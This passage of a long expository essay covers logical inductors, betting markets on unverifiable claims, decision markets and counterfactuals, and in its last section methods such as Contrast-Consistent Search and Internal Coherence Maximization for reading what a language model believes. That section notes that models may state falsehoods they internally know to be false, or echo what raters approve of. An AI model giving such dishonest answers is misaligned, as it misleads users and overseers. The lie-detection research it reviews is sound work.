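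So R recovers after every error, and the Π2 claim is true. But R recovers only on days when the reasoner assigns that claim a probability below 1 percent. There are infinitely many such days, so the limiting probability is at most 1 percent. The same argument works for one in a trillion, with a program only a few characters longer.

R can also lower its threshold after each recovery, from 1 percent to 1/2 percent, 1/3 percent, 1/4 percent and so on. The same argument shows that R never gets stuck, and the reasoner's probability for a true claim then goes to zero. That conflicts with non-dogmatism, the property that only refutable claims have probabilities that go to zero.

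A logical inductor is computable, coherent in the limit and non-dogmatic, so it fails the assumption of certainty about every true Π1 claim. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge this in a list of 17 properties that others have wanted from a reasoner about logic. They add that computability, full coherence and certainty about true Π1 claims are incompatible even if non-dogmatism is not required.

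The version of R with falling thresholds behaves differently when it consults a logical inductor over Peano arithmetic, and eventually gets stuck. If it recovered for ever, the claim "R recovers after every error" would be true, so Peano arithmetic could not refute it and the inductor's probability for it would have to stay above some positive number. But R can recover for ever only if that probability gets arbitrarily close to zero. The claim is therefore false, yet its probability never goes to zero, and the inductor never becomes certain that R has recovered for the last time. Peano arithmetic can't refute the claim either, because a refutation would send the probability to zero and make R recover again.

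The inductor therefore ends with some doubt about a true Π1 claim, whereas Sawin and Demski's reasoner ends up rejecting a true Π2 claim. As with the consistency of Peano arithmetic, the doubt does not extend to the finite versions. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for any computable function f, if a program never stops, the inductor's price on day n for "it stops within f(n) steps" goes to zero. Garrabrant (2015), in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, proposed a forerunner of logical induction. In the comments, a reader worried that the proposal would make a reasoner certain of all true Π1 claims and therefore disbelieve true Π2 ones. The reply drew the same distinction between the instances and the general claim.

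More computing power would not remove the doubt, because prices that left no doubt would be exploitable. Even an oracle that priced every arithmetical truth at a dollar and every falsehood at zero would be exploitable, because pricing "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" at zero violates non-dogmatism.

### Paying out on claims that observation can't settle

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, object that logical induction depends on a chosen theory. The deductive process settles bets by what the theory proves, and nothing in the framework explains why anyone should trust that theory. They would like the explanation to be that formal theories "make a lot of money on the market". The objection has force, because adding "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" to the Peano axioms gives a consistent theory, and a logical inductor that learned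 from its theorems would price this false sentence at a dollar.

They also complain that logical induction ignores the structure of "for all" and "there exists". This is partly unfair, since Peano arithmetic proves that if 7 has some property then there exists a number with it, and the prices come to reflect that link. But the price of "every number has the property" need not equal the limit of the prices for longer and longer finite lists of cases. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012) discusses the requirement that the two be equal, called the Gaifman condition. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh acknowledge that the prices in their market don't meet it either.

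They want to pay traders according to the facts, without relying on proofs. This is easy at the first level. A share in a Σ1 claim pays a dollar when somebody confirms the claim. A share in a Π1 claim pays a dollar at once, but the holder must return it if somebody refutes the claim.

For higher levels, checking a claim in a finite window that grows every day can give its share the wrong value. Under this rule, the share is worth a dollar on day t if the claim holds when all its numbers are limited to t or less. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh show that the rule fails for "some x is at least as large as every y". The claim is false, because x+1 is larger than x, but it is true in every window. Up to 10, for example, the number 10 is at least as large as all the others. The share would therefore be worth a dollar every day. Anyone who reads a program's log can make the same mistake by concluding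 that the errors have stopped, because every finite log that contains an error contains a last one, even if the errors never end.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that if the market includes all Σ4 or all Π4 sentences, no computable rule gives shares a daily value that converges to a dollar for every true sentence and to zero for every false one. "The value converges to a dollar" means that for every margin there exists a day such that, on all later days, the value is within that margin of a dollar. That is a Π3 claim. A successful rule would therefore turn every fourth-level claim into an equivalent third-level one. This is impossible because each level of the hierarchy contains claims that no lower level can express. The same lemma also excludes scoring rules, which reward forecasters according to the probability they assigned to the right answer.

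A variant of R shows that the failure already occurs two levels lower. (This step is not in the paper.) Let R run the payout rule, and recover on each day when the share in "R recovers after every error" is worth less than 50 cents. If R recovers forever, the claim is true but the share's value keeps dropping below 50 cents, so it doesn't converge to a dollar. If R gets stuck, the claim is false but the value never drops below 50 cents again, so it doesn't converge to zero. The rule fails in both cases, so no computable rule works even for all Π2 claims.

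### A game between a verifier and a falsifier

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh therefore replace the payout with a game adapted from the logician Jaakko Hintikka. A verifier defends the sentence and a falsifier attacks it. Whenever the sentence begins with "there exists", the verifier picks a number for the variable, and whenever it begins with "for all", the falsifier does. Once only a finite check remains, its winner receives a dollar.

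In the game for "some x is at least as large as every y", the verifier has to move first. If the verifier names 900, the falsifier names 901 and wins. In the game for "after every error it eventually recovers", the falsifier picks an error and the verifier has to name a later time when it recovers. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh let each player name a finite set of numbers instead of one, so a verifier who knows that either 3 or 8 will do, but not which, can name both.

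A share in a sentence is the right to play as its verifier. Its price reflects the chance of finding the winning moves, which can differ from the chance that the sentence is true. For example, the sentence "for every program there is a number of steps after which it has either stopped or will never stop" is plainly true. But a verifier who could always name such a number could tell which programs stop, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no computer can do that.

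A sentence is constructively true if the verifier has a computable strategy that beats every computable opponent, and constructively false if the falsifier has one. The prices of constructively true sentences converge to a dollar (the main theorem), and those of constructively false sentences converge to zero (a corollary). The sentence about stopping programs is neither. Its price also converges, but the paper leaves open what such limits mean.

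As stated, the theorem implies that computable prices converge to the truth on every Π2 claim, which is impossible. Every true Π2 claim is constructively true, because a verifier can answer any challenge by searching until it finds a recovery. Every false one is constructively false, because a falsifier can be programmed to name an error that has no recovery. Letting R consult the market price instead of the payout shows that computable prices cannot converge in every case.

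The gap is probably that the rules let players pass for as long as they need to work out a move. A verifier who has to name a recovery that never comes can search forever, so the falsifier never collects the dollar. A deadline would force a result, but verifiers would then lose on true claims whenever the recovery came after it. The market has the same difficulty as someone watching the program.

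Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh worry that strategies for one side may take much more computation than strategies for the other, which would affect what traders pay. They suggest selling the strategies in a separate market and adding their cost back when inferring a probability from the price.

### Convergence with probability one

Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir proved in 1982 that a reasoner can converge to the truth at every level of the hierarchy. Their reasoner starts certain of all the truths of arithmetic and uncertain only about the world, for example about which days a machine will fail. It revises its probabilities by the usual rule as observations come in. If the complete, infinite record of observations would determine the answer to every question, then, with probability one, the reasoner's probability for each claim converges to 1 if the claim is true and to 0 if it is false.

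This doesn't contradict Sawin and Demski, because Gaifman and Snir's probabilities are not computable. Alfred Tarski proved that the language of arithmetic can't even define the set of its own true sentences, so no program could compute this reasoner's beliefs, and R could not consult them.

Convergence "with probability one" allows for an exceptional set of records to which the reasoner assigns probability zero. On those records the reasoner may never reach the truth. Gong et al. (2021) discuss a related theorem, published by Joseph Doob in 1953, that allows for the same kind of exception. In 2013, the philosopher Gordon Belot objected that such theorems hide failures in the exceptional set.

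Suppose, for example, that a reasoner wonders whether a machine's errors will ever end. The reasoner gives 50 percent to the hypothesis that a fair coin decides each day, forever, whether the machine fails. The other 50 percent goes to the hypothesis that the coin decides only through some day N, after which there are no more errors. Under this second hypothesis, N is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, and so on.

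Now suppose that the machine makes errors on days 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and so on. By day 99, after 89 days without an error, the reasoner gives odds of about 4 × 10^23 to 1 that the errors eventually stop. The error on day 100 changes this to about 10^30 to 1 that they don't. After some quiet weeks, the reasoner is again confident that they stop, until the error on day 1,000 reverses its opinion. It keeps swinging between near-certainty in each answer forever, although the errors never stop. The theorem still holds, because the reasoner gave this record probability zero.

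One could add this pattern to the list of hypotheses, but others would remain. If new observations can always push a reasoner's opinion to either side, some record will push it back and forth without end. Belot showed that for such a reasoner the records that cause failure are typical in the topological sense, meaning that the remaining records form a negligible set. Yet the reasoner is certain in advance that it won't encounter any of the records that cause failure. Belot considered this a kind of arrogance built into Bayesian reasoning.

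Jessi Cisewski and colleagues replied in 2018 that this notion of "typical" is self-defeating. In the same topological sense, the long-run frequency of errors never settles in a typical record, so anyone guided by this notion would have to be certain, before seeing any data, that the frequency won't settle. This is a good reason not to equate topological size with likelihood. The argument is less reassuring when the process being predicted reacts to the predictions, as R does.

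Adam Elga pointed out in 2016 that Belot's argument relies on countable additivity, the rule that the probability that one of an infinite list of exclusive possibilities holds is the sum of their separate probabilities. Without this rule, a reasoner can assign a positive probability to its own failure to converge. But some of the probabilities this permits approach certainty in a falsehood, and Gong et al. call these deceptive. Gong et al. deny that deceptive probabilities are modest, though for a different reason from Belot's.

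### Why the limit prices are not a logical inductor

Logical induction counts a trader's unlimited gains even if the set of plausible worlds in which they arise has probability zero. As a result, Diffractor's post *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* shows, an inductor's limit prices would be exploitable if somebody skipped the learning and published them every day from the start.

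The argument is easiest with the symbols b1, b2, b3 and so on, which no listed theorem mentions. Exactly one of the 1,024 combinations of truth values for the first ten symbols is true, so the prices of these combinations add up to a dollar, and at least one costs no more than about a tenth of a cent. A trader works through all the combinations of one symbol, then two, then three, and so on. Each day it buys a dollar's worth of one combination and sells those shares the next day at the same price, since prices never change.

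The trader never has more than a dollar at risk. By the time it has worked through the combinations of ten symbols, it has at some point held at least 1,024 shares, each worth a dollar if a particular combination is true. With twenty symbols the number is over a million, and it grows without limit as symbols are added. A real logical inductor avoids this because its prices move, so the trader can't rely on getting the dollar back.

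Diffractor's own example used statements about the consistency of stronger and stronger theories. A comment under the post points out that some of the combinations are impossible, because the consistency of a stronger theory implies that of a weaker one. The comment suggests using self-referential sentences instead, and the argument then works.

The post considers two ways to relax the criterion so that limit prices would pass. The first is to require that a trader's wealth grow towards infinity in some world, not merely spike on the days when it holds the right shares. The same comment sketches a trader that would defeat this. It spends 50 cents, then 25, then 12.5 and so on, each time buying shares in a longer "and" sentence whose price per share is no more than the sum spent. It gets at least one share each time and keeps them all. If every part of these sentences is true, its wealth grows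 without limit from a total outlay of a dollar. The second way is to count a trader's gains only if the worlds in which they are unlimited have a positive total probability. That would give logical induction the same exemption that Belot criticised in the convergence theorems.

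## What an untaken action would have led to

The claims in the last two sections are hard to settle because of their logical form. "Option B would have paid ten dollars" has a much simpler form. Trying option B would have settled it, but it stays unsettled because somebody chose option A.

Suppose a company wants to know how much it would earn from each of two actions, A and B, and opens a betting market on each. A contract on B pays a dollar for every unit that B earns. If the company takes A instead, it cancels all trades in B and everyone gets their money back. When the markets close, the company takes the action with the higher price. Economists call this a decision market.

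Suppose A earns 5, B would earn 10, and the price of A is $5. What happens next depends on B's closing price.

| Closing price of B | Action the company takes | Result for someone who bought B at that price |
|---|---|---|
| $12 | B | loses $2 |
| $7 | B | gains $3 |
| $4 | A | gets $4 back |
| $2 | A | gets $2 back |

If the company faces the same choice every month, a price of $12 won't last, because it costs the buyers money. But at a price of $2, everyone gets a refund. The people who sold at $2 were wrong by $8 per contract but lose nothing, so they can hold the price down again next month.

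A trader who knows what B is worth can profit only by pushing its price above $5, because the company won't take B otherwise. Raising it from $2 to $4 earns nothing. If nobody has enough money to outbid the sellers, the company keeps taking A and earns half of what it could. Its records will show no error, because every contract that paid out paid exactly its price.

### Conditional prices and the "five and ten" problem

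In a logical inductor, the equivalent of the refunded contract is the conditional price, which is the price of "X and Y" divided by the price of Y. Garrabrant and colleagues cap this ratio at 1 because early prices can be incoherent. If "X and Y" cost 12 cents on a day when Y cost 1 cent, the uncapped ratio would be 12.

As long as Y is consistent with the theory, these prices form a logical inductor for the theory with Y added, which is the strong guarantee described earlier. If the deductive process refutes Y, the guarantee becomes empty because the enlarged theory is contradictory and has no plausible worlds. No trader can then exploit any prices, so any prices would qualify as a logical inductor.

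Garrabrant and colleagues use Fermat's last theorem to illustrate the difficulty. In 1993 a mathematician could sensibly say what would follow if the theorem were false. Since the 1994 proof, everything follows from its falsity, including 1=2. They expect an inductor's conditional prices to be reasonable while a refutation is still far off, but they have not proved this.

An agent that chooses by conditional prices meets this difficulty at every choice, because taking A refutes "the agent takes B". The standard illustration is the "five and ten" problem, in which an agent can take either $5 or $10 and works out what would follow from each choice. Traditional models supply a function from actions to outcomes, so each action has an outcome whether or not the agent takes it. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, point out that an agent that is part of its environment has no such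 function. It has to reason about sentences that describe itself, and in ordinary logic "if the agent takes the ten, it gets nothing" is true whenever the agent takes the five. An agent that relied on this sentence would take the five, which would make the sentence true.

In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant (2017) set up the problem for an agent that consults a logical inductor and found that, with some logical inductors, the agent fails to learn to take the ten.

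The swap that earlier produced two inductors with different limits also gives a simple example of the same failure, though this version is not in Garrabrant's post. A deductive process can list observations as well as theorems. Suppose it lists each day's action and payment on the following day, and the agent always takes A and gets 5. The process lists nothing about B except that it pays either 10 or nothing. Suppose also that the inductor always prices "B pays 10", conditional on the agent taking B, at 80 cents, so the expected payment from B is 8.

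Swapping "the agent takes B and gets 10" with "the agent takes B and gets nothing" throughout the price table gives a second table. No item on the list distinguishes these two statements, so the second table is also a logical inductor, and under its prices the expected payoff from B is 2. An agent that uses the second table will take A every day, which produces exactly the observations the example assumed.

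The error is hard to see in the ordinary prices. In the second table, on a day when "the agent takes B" costs 0.1 cents, "the agent takes B and gets 10" costs 0.02 cents. Both sentences are false, so both near-zero prices are accurate, but the ratio between them is wrong.

A trader could bet against this ratio by buying one share of "the agent takes B and gets 10" and selling a fifth of a share of "the agent takes B". The sale pays for the purchase, and both shares become worthless if the agent takes A. According to a comment under Garrabrant's post, a trader who is wrong about B therefore loses money only if the agent sometimes takes B. It isn't enough for the market to give B a positive probability.

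### Causes or correlations

Refunds can also distort the price of an action that the company does take. The economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets in 1999 as a way to advise decisions, and later called government by such markets "futarchy". Dynomight (2025) objected in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that these markets measure correlations, while decisions require knowledge of causes.

People with high vitamin D levels are about 44 percent less likely to die in a given year than people with low levels. They are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke, and randomised trials suggest that vitamin D has at most a small effect. A trader who thought vitamin D had no effect would still bet on fewer deaths in a market conditional on high levels. Similarly, Tesla's share price might be lower if the board fired Elon Musk, even if a new chief executive would do a better job, because investors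 could take the firing as a sign that the chair of the board wanted to ruin him.

Letting the market make the decision doesn't remove the problem. In Dynomight's main example, coin A lands heads 60 percent of the time. Coin B either always lands heads or always lands tails, with a 59 percent chance that it's the heads coin. The organisers flip whichever coin has the higher price, pay a dollar for heads, and refund bets on the other coin. If traders expect to learn the truth about B before the market closes, they can buy B at 90 cents without risk. If B is the heads coin, they gain 10 cents. Otherwise its price collapses, the organisers flip A, and the traders get a refund.

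Bolton Bailey ran this market on the prediction site Manifold and revealed the nature of coin B a day before the close. Before then, according to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, traders had pushed coin B up to about 90 percent.

The market still picked the right coin at the close, so Dynomight devised a version in which it may pick the wrong one. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the market closes and the same chance that the organisers reveal coin B. If B's price stays above A's until B is revealed, a buyer breaks even at about 74 cents. The market may therefore close with B at 74 cents and A at 60, and the organisers then flip B, which has the lower chance of heads.

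In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agreed that prices in both versions would be badly biased. He attributed the bias to the order of events, in which traders set prices, new information arrives, and only then does somebody decide. His 2002 slides, *Conditional Markets*, had already listed this "decision selection bias" as a potential problem. The remedies are to let people with inside information trade and to announce the time of the decision just beforehand. If the right time to decide is uncertain, one can hold a market before each possible time, with "wait" as a third option.

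These remedies work because, as Hanson argues in *Decision Selection Bias*, the bias arises only when the decision depends on information that the prices don't reflect. They don't help the company that never takes B. Nobody there has inside information or expects any, and the price of B stays at $2 because no bet on B ever pays out.

Dynomight also proved a theorem that applies here. Suppose a market refunds all bets whenever the final price is below some threshold. Take two traders who agree about everything that happens above the threshold, and about how likely the price is to reach it. One thinks the action would pay 10 in the cases where the market rejects it, and the other thinks it would pay nothing. Both will pay the same amount for a contract, whatever the payout formula, because they disagree only about cases where they get their money back. No formula can therefore recover their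 opinions from their bets. The only solution is to break the theorem's assumption by sometimes taking an action that the market has rejected.

### Taking every action some of the time

Refunds can also reward lying. Suppose the company's two prices are now $5 for A and $9 for B, and a trader knows that A would earn 8 and B would earn 10. An honest trader would buy both contracts. The company would take B, and the trader would gain $1 on each B contract. A dishonest trader would buy A and sell B until B's price fell below A's. The company would then take A, and the trader would gain up to $3 on each A contract and get a refund on B.

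*General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) traces the difficulty to the fact that the decision-maker takes only one action and so can check only one of the forecasts. A market is strictly proper if a trader's expected reward is higher for an honest forecast than for any other. In 2011, Yiling Chen and co-authors proved which decision markets are strictly proper. According to *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021), they are exactly those that choose an action at random and give every action a non-zero probability. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) adds that always taking the action with the best price can fail to reward honesty whichever scoring rule the market uses.

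To restore the incentives, the company can scale up the bets on rarely taken actions. In the original example, suppose it takes B with a probability of 1 percent and multiplies all gains and losses on B by 100. Someone who buys B at $2 then has a 1 percent chance of gaining $800. The average gain is $8, the same as if the company always took B. People who keep selling at $2 now lose money on average, so they can't hold the price down forever.

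If the low price is correct and B earns only 2, each random choice of B costs the company 3, or an average of 0.03 per decision. Reducing the probability to 0.1 percent lowers the average cost, but the company must then multiply the bets by 1,000. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) notes that small probabilities make rewards highly variable and expose the decision-maker to large worst-case losses. For some actions, such as starting a war, even a 0.1 percent chance is unacceptable.

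Hanson has suggested two less disruptive versions. In one, the decision-maker rolls two dice and, on a double one, flips a coin to decide whether to change policy. Traders bet on what will happen if the decision is made by coin flip, and each option has a 1 in 72 chance of being chosen this way. In the other, the decision-maker randomly rejects 5 percent of the changes it would otherwise adopt. This gives good estimates of what happens without a change, and it is safer than adopting changes at random. But it never tests a change that the market has wrongly rejected, so it would leave B at $2.

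Random choice also helps an agent that consults a logical inductor. If the agent takes B on 1 percent of days, and no efficient method predicts which days, the price of "the agent takes B" no longer tends to zero. A trader who bets that B pays 10 then collects about once in a hundred days, so the conditional price has to approach the truth.

### Testing a promise by following it

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) defines a reward only for the action that the agent takes and leaves the value of untaken actions undefined. Each hypothesis in the framework recommends an action and promises a reward for it. The agent tests a hypothesis by following its recommendation. In every round, the agent also estimates the reward it is about to get.

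Oesterheld and colleagues impose two requirements on the agent. Its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average in the long run, and it needs evidence to keep rejecting a hypothesis that promises a higher reward than the agent estimates. The agent gathers this evidence by testing the hypothesis and keeping a running total of the rewards it receives minus the rewards promised. It may reject the hypothesis infinitely often only if this total falls without limit.

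| Hypothesis | Result of each test | Total after 10 tests | If the agent's estimate stays at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take B, which will pay 12 | 10 − 12 = −2 | −20 | It may keep rejecting, with further tests |
| Take B, which will pay 10 | 10 − 10 = 0 | 0 | It must eventually stop rejecting |
| Take B, which will pay 9 | 10 − 9 = +1 | +10 | It must eventually stop rejecting |

An agent that never tries B has a total of zero for all three hypotheses, so it has no grounds to keep rejecting any of them. The second hypothesis forces the agent to raise its estimate to at least 10. Its estimates can't exceed its rewards on average, so it must also earn 10 on average, which it can do only by taking B almost all the time. Unlike in the decision market, underestimates of B therefore can't last.

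Oesterheld and colleagues construct an agent that does this without random choice, using an auction in which each hypothesis bids no more than its wealth. The highest bidder determines the action, pays the amount it promised and receives the reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, so even one that has lost everything can eventually bid again. The allowances shrink quickly enough that their average per round is almost zero.

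The guarantees hold only in the limit, and the wait can be extremely long. In one scheme from the paper, hypothesis i receives 1/(n × i²) in round n, on a scale where the best possible reward is 1. Suppose that B gives a reward of 1, A gives 0.5, and a hypothesis that recommends A always bids 0.5. If the tenth hypothesis is the first to recommend B, it will need about 3 × 10^21 rounds to save enough to outbid its rival.

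Oesterheld and colleagues have a further reason not to assign values to untaken actions. Suppose one option pays 0.5 for certain, and the other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and nothing if it chooses the second. An agent that takes the first option can always calculate that the second "would have paid" 1, but it gets nothing whenever it acts on this. An agent can't minimise regret here, meaning the shortfall from what another option would have paid, without choosing at random. The auction agent learns to take the certain 0.5.

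The drawback of this approach is that it cannot express some questions. If B gave a reward of 0 every time the agent tried it, the agent could reject B with good reason. The theory cannot even express the claim that B would have given a reward of 10 in the other rounds.

### What a trial cannot settle

A randomised trial can settle what a policy does on average. Researchers give a drug to a random half of the patients, and with enough patients the difference between the two groups gets as close as they like to the average effect. But they may still not know what would have happened to a particular patient who took the drug if that patient had gone without it.

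Suppose that in a drug trial, half of the patients who take the drug recover, and so do half of those who don't. Perhaps the drug does nothing, and the same patients would have recovered either way. Or perhaps half of all patients recover only with the drug, and the other half only without it. The trial gives the same results in both cases, however large it is, even though the drug caused none of the recoveries among those who took it in the first case and all of them in the second.

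Trials can still limit the possible answers. If 90 percent of patients recover with the drug and 10 percent without it, at least 80 percent recover only with the drug. For a random patient who took the drug and recovered, the probability that they would not have recovered without it is between 89 and 100 percent, and adding more patients to the trial would not narrow this range.

Sometimes a known mechanism shows what an untaken action would have led to. In another experiment on Manifold, a market played rock-paper-scissors against a user called Tumbles, who fixed each move before trading began. If Tumbles had chosen rock, paper would have won even if the market played something else, because the rules are known and the market's choice could not affect Tumbles's move. In medicine and politics, the result of an untaken action can seldom be worked out this way.

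Philosophers disagree about what makes such a claim true when no mechanism fixes the answer. Robert Stalnaker proposed in 1968 that "if B had happened, C would have happened" is true if C holds in the possible world most like ours in which B happens. David Lewis objected in 1973 that there may be no single most similar world. If a fair coin is never tossed, for example, the closest worlds in which it is tossed include some where it lands heads and some where it lands tails. Lewis counted a "would" claim as true only if C holds in all the closest worlds, so on his view "it would have landed heads" and "it would have landed tails" are both false.

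Stalnaker replied in 1981 that when several worlds are tied for closest, it is indeterminate which one is selected. "It would have landed heads" then has no definite truth value, and neither does "it would have landed tails". But "it would have landed heads or it would have landed tails" is true, because it is true whichever world is selected. Stalnaker thus keeps the principle that one answer or the other holds, but leaves some claims about untaken actions neither true nor false. Lewis gives every such claim a truth value, but in cases like this he has to count both answers as false.

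The two views imply different prices for a bet on the coin. For Lewis, a share in "it would have landed heads" is worthless, and so is a share in "it would have landed tails". The natural opinion that each has a 50 percent chance must then be about something else, such as the chance that the coin would have had. On Stalnaker's view, the two shares together are worth a dollar, and 50 cents each is a reasonable price. This better fits how people talk about missed chances, but it requires only that the two prices add up to a dollar. Prices of 90 and 10 cents would also do so, and since the coin was never tossed, there is no result to correct them.

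## Finding what a model believes from consistency alone

A language model learns to predict the next word of a text, and it can write something false even when its inner workings contain the right answer. It may be imitating a common misconception, or it may have learned to produce what human raters approve of. Asking a model what it believes is therefore unreliable. Researchers would like to read the belief from inside the model, but nobody has a list of the model's beliefs to check the reading against.

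Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a way to find what a model believes without an answer key. They relied on the requirement that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to one, the same requirement that allowed so many different bets on the untossed coin.

### Contrast-Consistent Search

Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) turns each yes-or-no question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The model processes both texts, and CCS records its activations, the numbers that a layer of the network computes on the way to a prediction. All the "Yes" texts share features that have nothing to do with truth, so CCS subtracts their average activations from the activations of each "Yes" text. It does the same for the "No" texts.

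A probe then converts the activations into a probability that the text is true. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the weights to minimise a penalty, called the loss. If the probe gives the "Yes" text a probability of p and the "No" text a probability of q, the loss for that pair is

(p + q − 1)² + (the smaller of p and q)².

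The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to one. The second penalises probabilities near 0.5, because otherwise a probe could satisfy the first by outputting 0.5 for everything.

| "Cats are mammals: Yes" | "Cats are mammals: No" | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
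| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |

The first two probes give opposite answers but have the same loss. Reversing the sign of every weight turns one into the other, so the loss can't be used to distinguish a probe that is always right from one that is always wrong.

Burns and colleagues acknowledge that consistency alone doesn't show which side of a probe means "true". When they score a probe, they try both readings and keep the more accurate one, so no probe can score below 50 percent. They also describe a way to identify the sides without knowing the answers. Joining a true statement to a false one with "and" produces a false statement, so whichever side the probe puts it on must be the "false" side.

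Across ten sets of questions and five models, CCS was right 71.2 percent of the time on average, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers and 83.7 percent for probes trained on the correct answers. In one test, the text began with several questions answered wrongly, to push the model toward more wrong answers. The accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while CCS's accuracy rose from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. CCS had apparently found something in the model that the misleading text didn't disturb.

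### Other features that pass the same test

Burns and colleagues had argued that few features of a model besides truth would be consistent in this way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can be consistent in this way too. For example, a probe could give 1 to the "Yes" text and 0 to the "No" text when the question has an even number of letters, and the reverse when the number is odd. The two probabilities always add up to one and the smaller is always zero, so the loss is zero.

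They also proved that any probe can be converted into one that gives any chosen pattern of answers, with no change in the loss. One simply exchanges the two probabilities, as in the first two rows of the table, for each question whose answer is to change. With ten questions, all 1,024 patterns of answers have a probe with the same loss. (The proof first corrects a lopsidedness in the original formula, which gives a loss of 0.13 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 but only 0.05 for the mirror image, 0.1 and 0.7.)

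The theorems leave open whether a probe as simple as a weighted sum can express these patterns, and whether training would find them. So Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments, mostly on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each of a set of positive and negative film reviews, then trained the probe 50 times from different starting weights. Its accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50 percent, the same as chance, and in many runs it identified the added word with 100 percent accuracy.

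No real set of questions would contain such an odd feature, so the next experiment used an opinion. The text introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews and then said she thought the review was positive or negative, chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion but not the sentiment of the review.

In a third experiment, Alice never gave an opinion on the item in question. The text only showed her sorting earlier items by topic and answering wrongly whenever the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. Almost half the CCS probes gave the wrong answer about companies, as Alice would have, but did well on other topics. Probes trained with correct answers worked well throughout, so the correct answers could still be recovered from the model's activations.

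It is less certain that any probe detected an opinion itself. The probe in the film experiment did not detect the model's view of the film, and Farquhar and colleagues note that it may have detected only which word, "positive" or "negative", occurred twice in the text.

They also compared CCS with principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the activations vary most and ignores consistency. The two methods agreed more often than their accuracies alone would predict. This suggests that the consistency requirement had little effect on what CCS found, and that both methods mostly detect whatever is most prominent in the activations.

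Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found a failure that required no planted feature. They tested probes on the 33-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA, using plain sentences and their negations, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". At three layers, the probes achieved losses between 0.003 and 0.013, about as low as the loss for 0.9 and 0.1 in the table, but their accuracy was between 50 and 57 percent.

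The probe had learned to detect the word "not": at the last layer, its average probability was 0.97 for sentences without a negation and 0.04 for sentences with one. Subtracting the averages should have hidden this difference, but these probes had an extra layer of 100 units and could use subtler traces of grammar than a weighted sum can.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) attributes such failures to an unstated assumption. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference within each pair, and CCS then relies on knowledge being the next most prominent. The paper proposes sorting the activations into clusters and subtracting the averages within each one, which removes a feature like "Banana" or "Shed" if the clusters form around it. This helps with features that split the data cleanly, but the method still relies on knowledge being the most prominent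 difference that remains.

### Labels that predict one another

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) uses a more demanding kind of consistency. Its algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), labels a whole collection of claims true or false and scores the labels as a set, without examining activations.

Most of the score comes from mutual predictability. For each claim, the algorithm shows the model all the other claims with their labels and records the probability the model assigns to this claim's label, then adds up the logarithms of these probabilities. The score is high if the labels follow a single idea that the model has already learned. The algorithm deducts points for contradictions, such as labelling two different answers to the same sum as true. Without this deduction, the algorithm could make the labels perfectly predictable by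 labelling every claim true.

In one example, the four claims are that lying is more harmless than honesty, that cheating on a computer program's tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse of each. A claim and its reverse must have opposite labels, which leaves four of the sixteen possible labellings. One of these favours honesty and cheating, and another favours lying and correct code, so the labels within each predict one another badly. The other two favour either honesty and correct code or lying and cheating. They are mirror images, so the CCS loss would be the same for both. But the model has learned from text how people use "true" and "harmless", so it assigns a higher probability to the labelling that favours honesty and correct code.

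A collection of 2,560 claims has far too many possible labellings to try them all. ICM starts with about eight random labels. It then picks a claim, gives it the label the model rates most probable, repairs any contradictions and keeps the change if the score goes up. Early in the search it also keeps some changes that lower the score, so it doesn't get stuck with bad initial labels. Even when all the initial labels were wrong, the final accuracy dropped only moderately.

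The table shows how accurate models were after training on labels from different sources, with CCS for comparison.

| Task | Correct labels | Human labels | ICM labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check solutions to school maths problems | 78.1% | – | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Recognise common misconceptions | 92.0% | – | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Pick the more helpful and harmless reply | – | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |
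| Tell which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5% | – | 79.7% | – |

In the third row, a majority vote of four people decided which answers were correct, so the score measures agreement with human opinion. The fourth row is more informative because the bloggers had stated their gender, so the experimenters knew the right answers even though people are bad at working them out from the posts. The five people Wen and colleagues recruited were right about 60 percent of the time.

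Wen and colleagues also trained a version of the assistant Claude 4 Sonnet with ICM labels instead of human ones. In scoring by another model, it matched its human-supervised counterpart on average, doing better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code.

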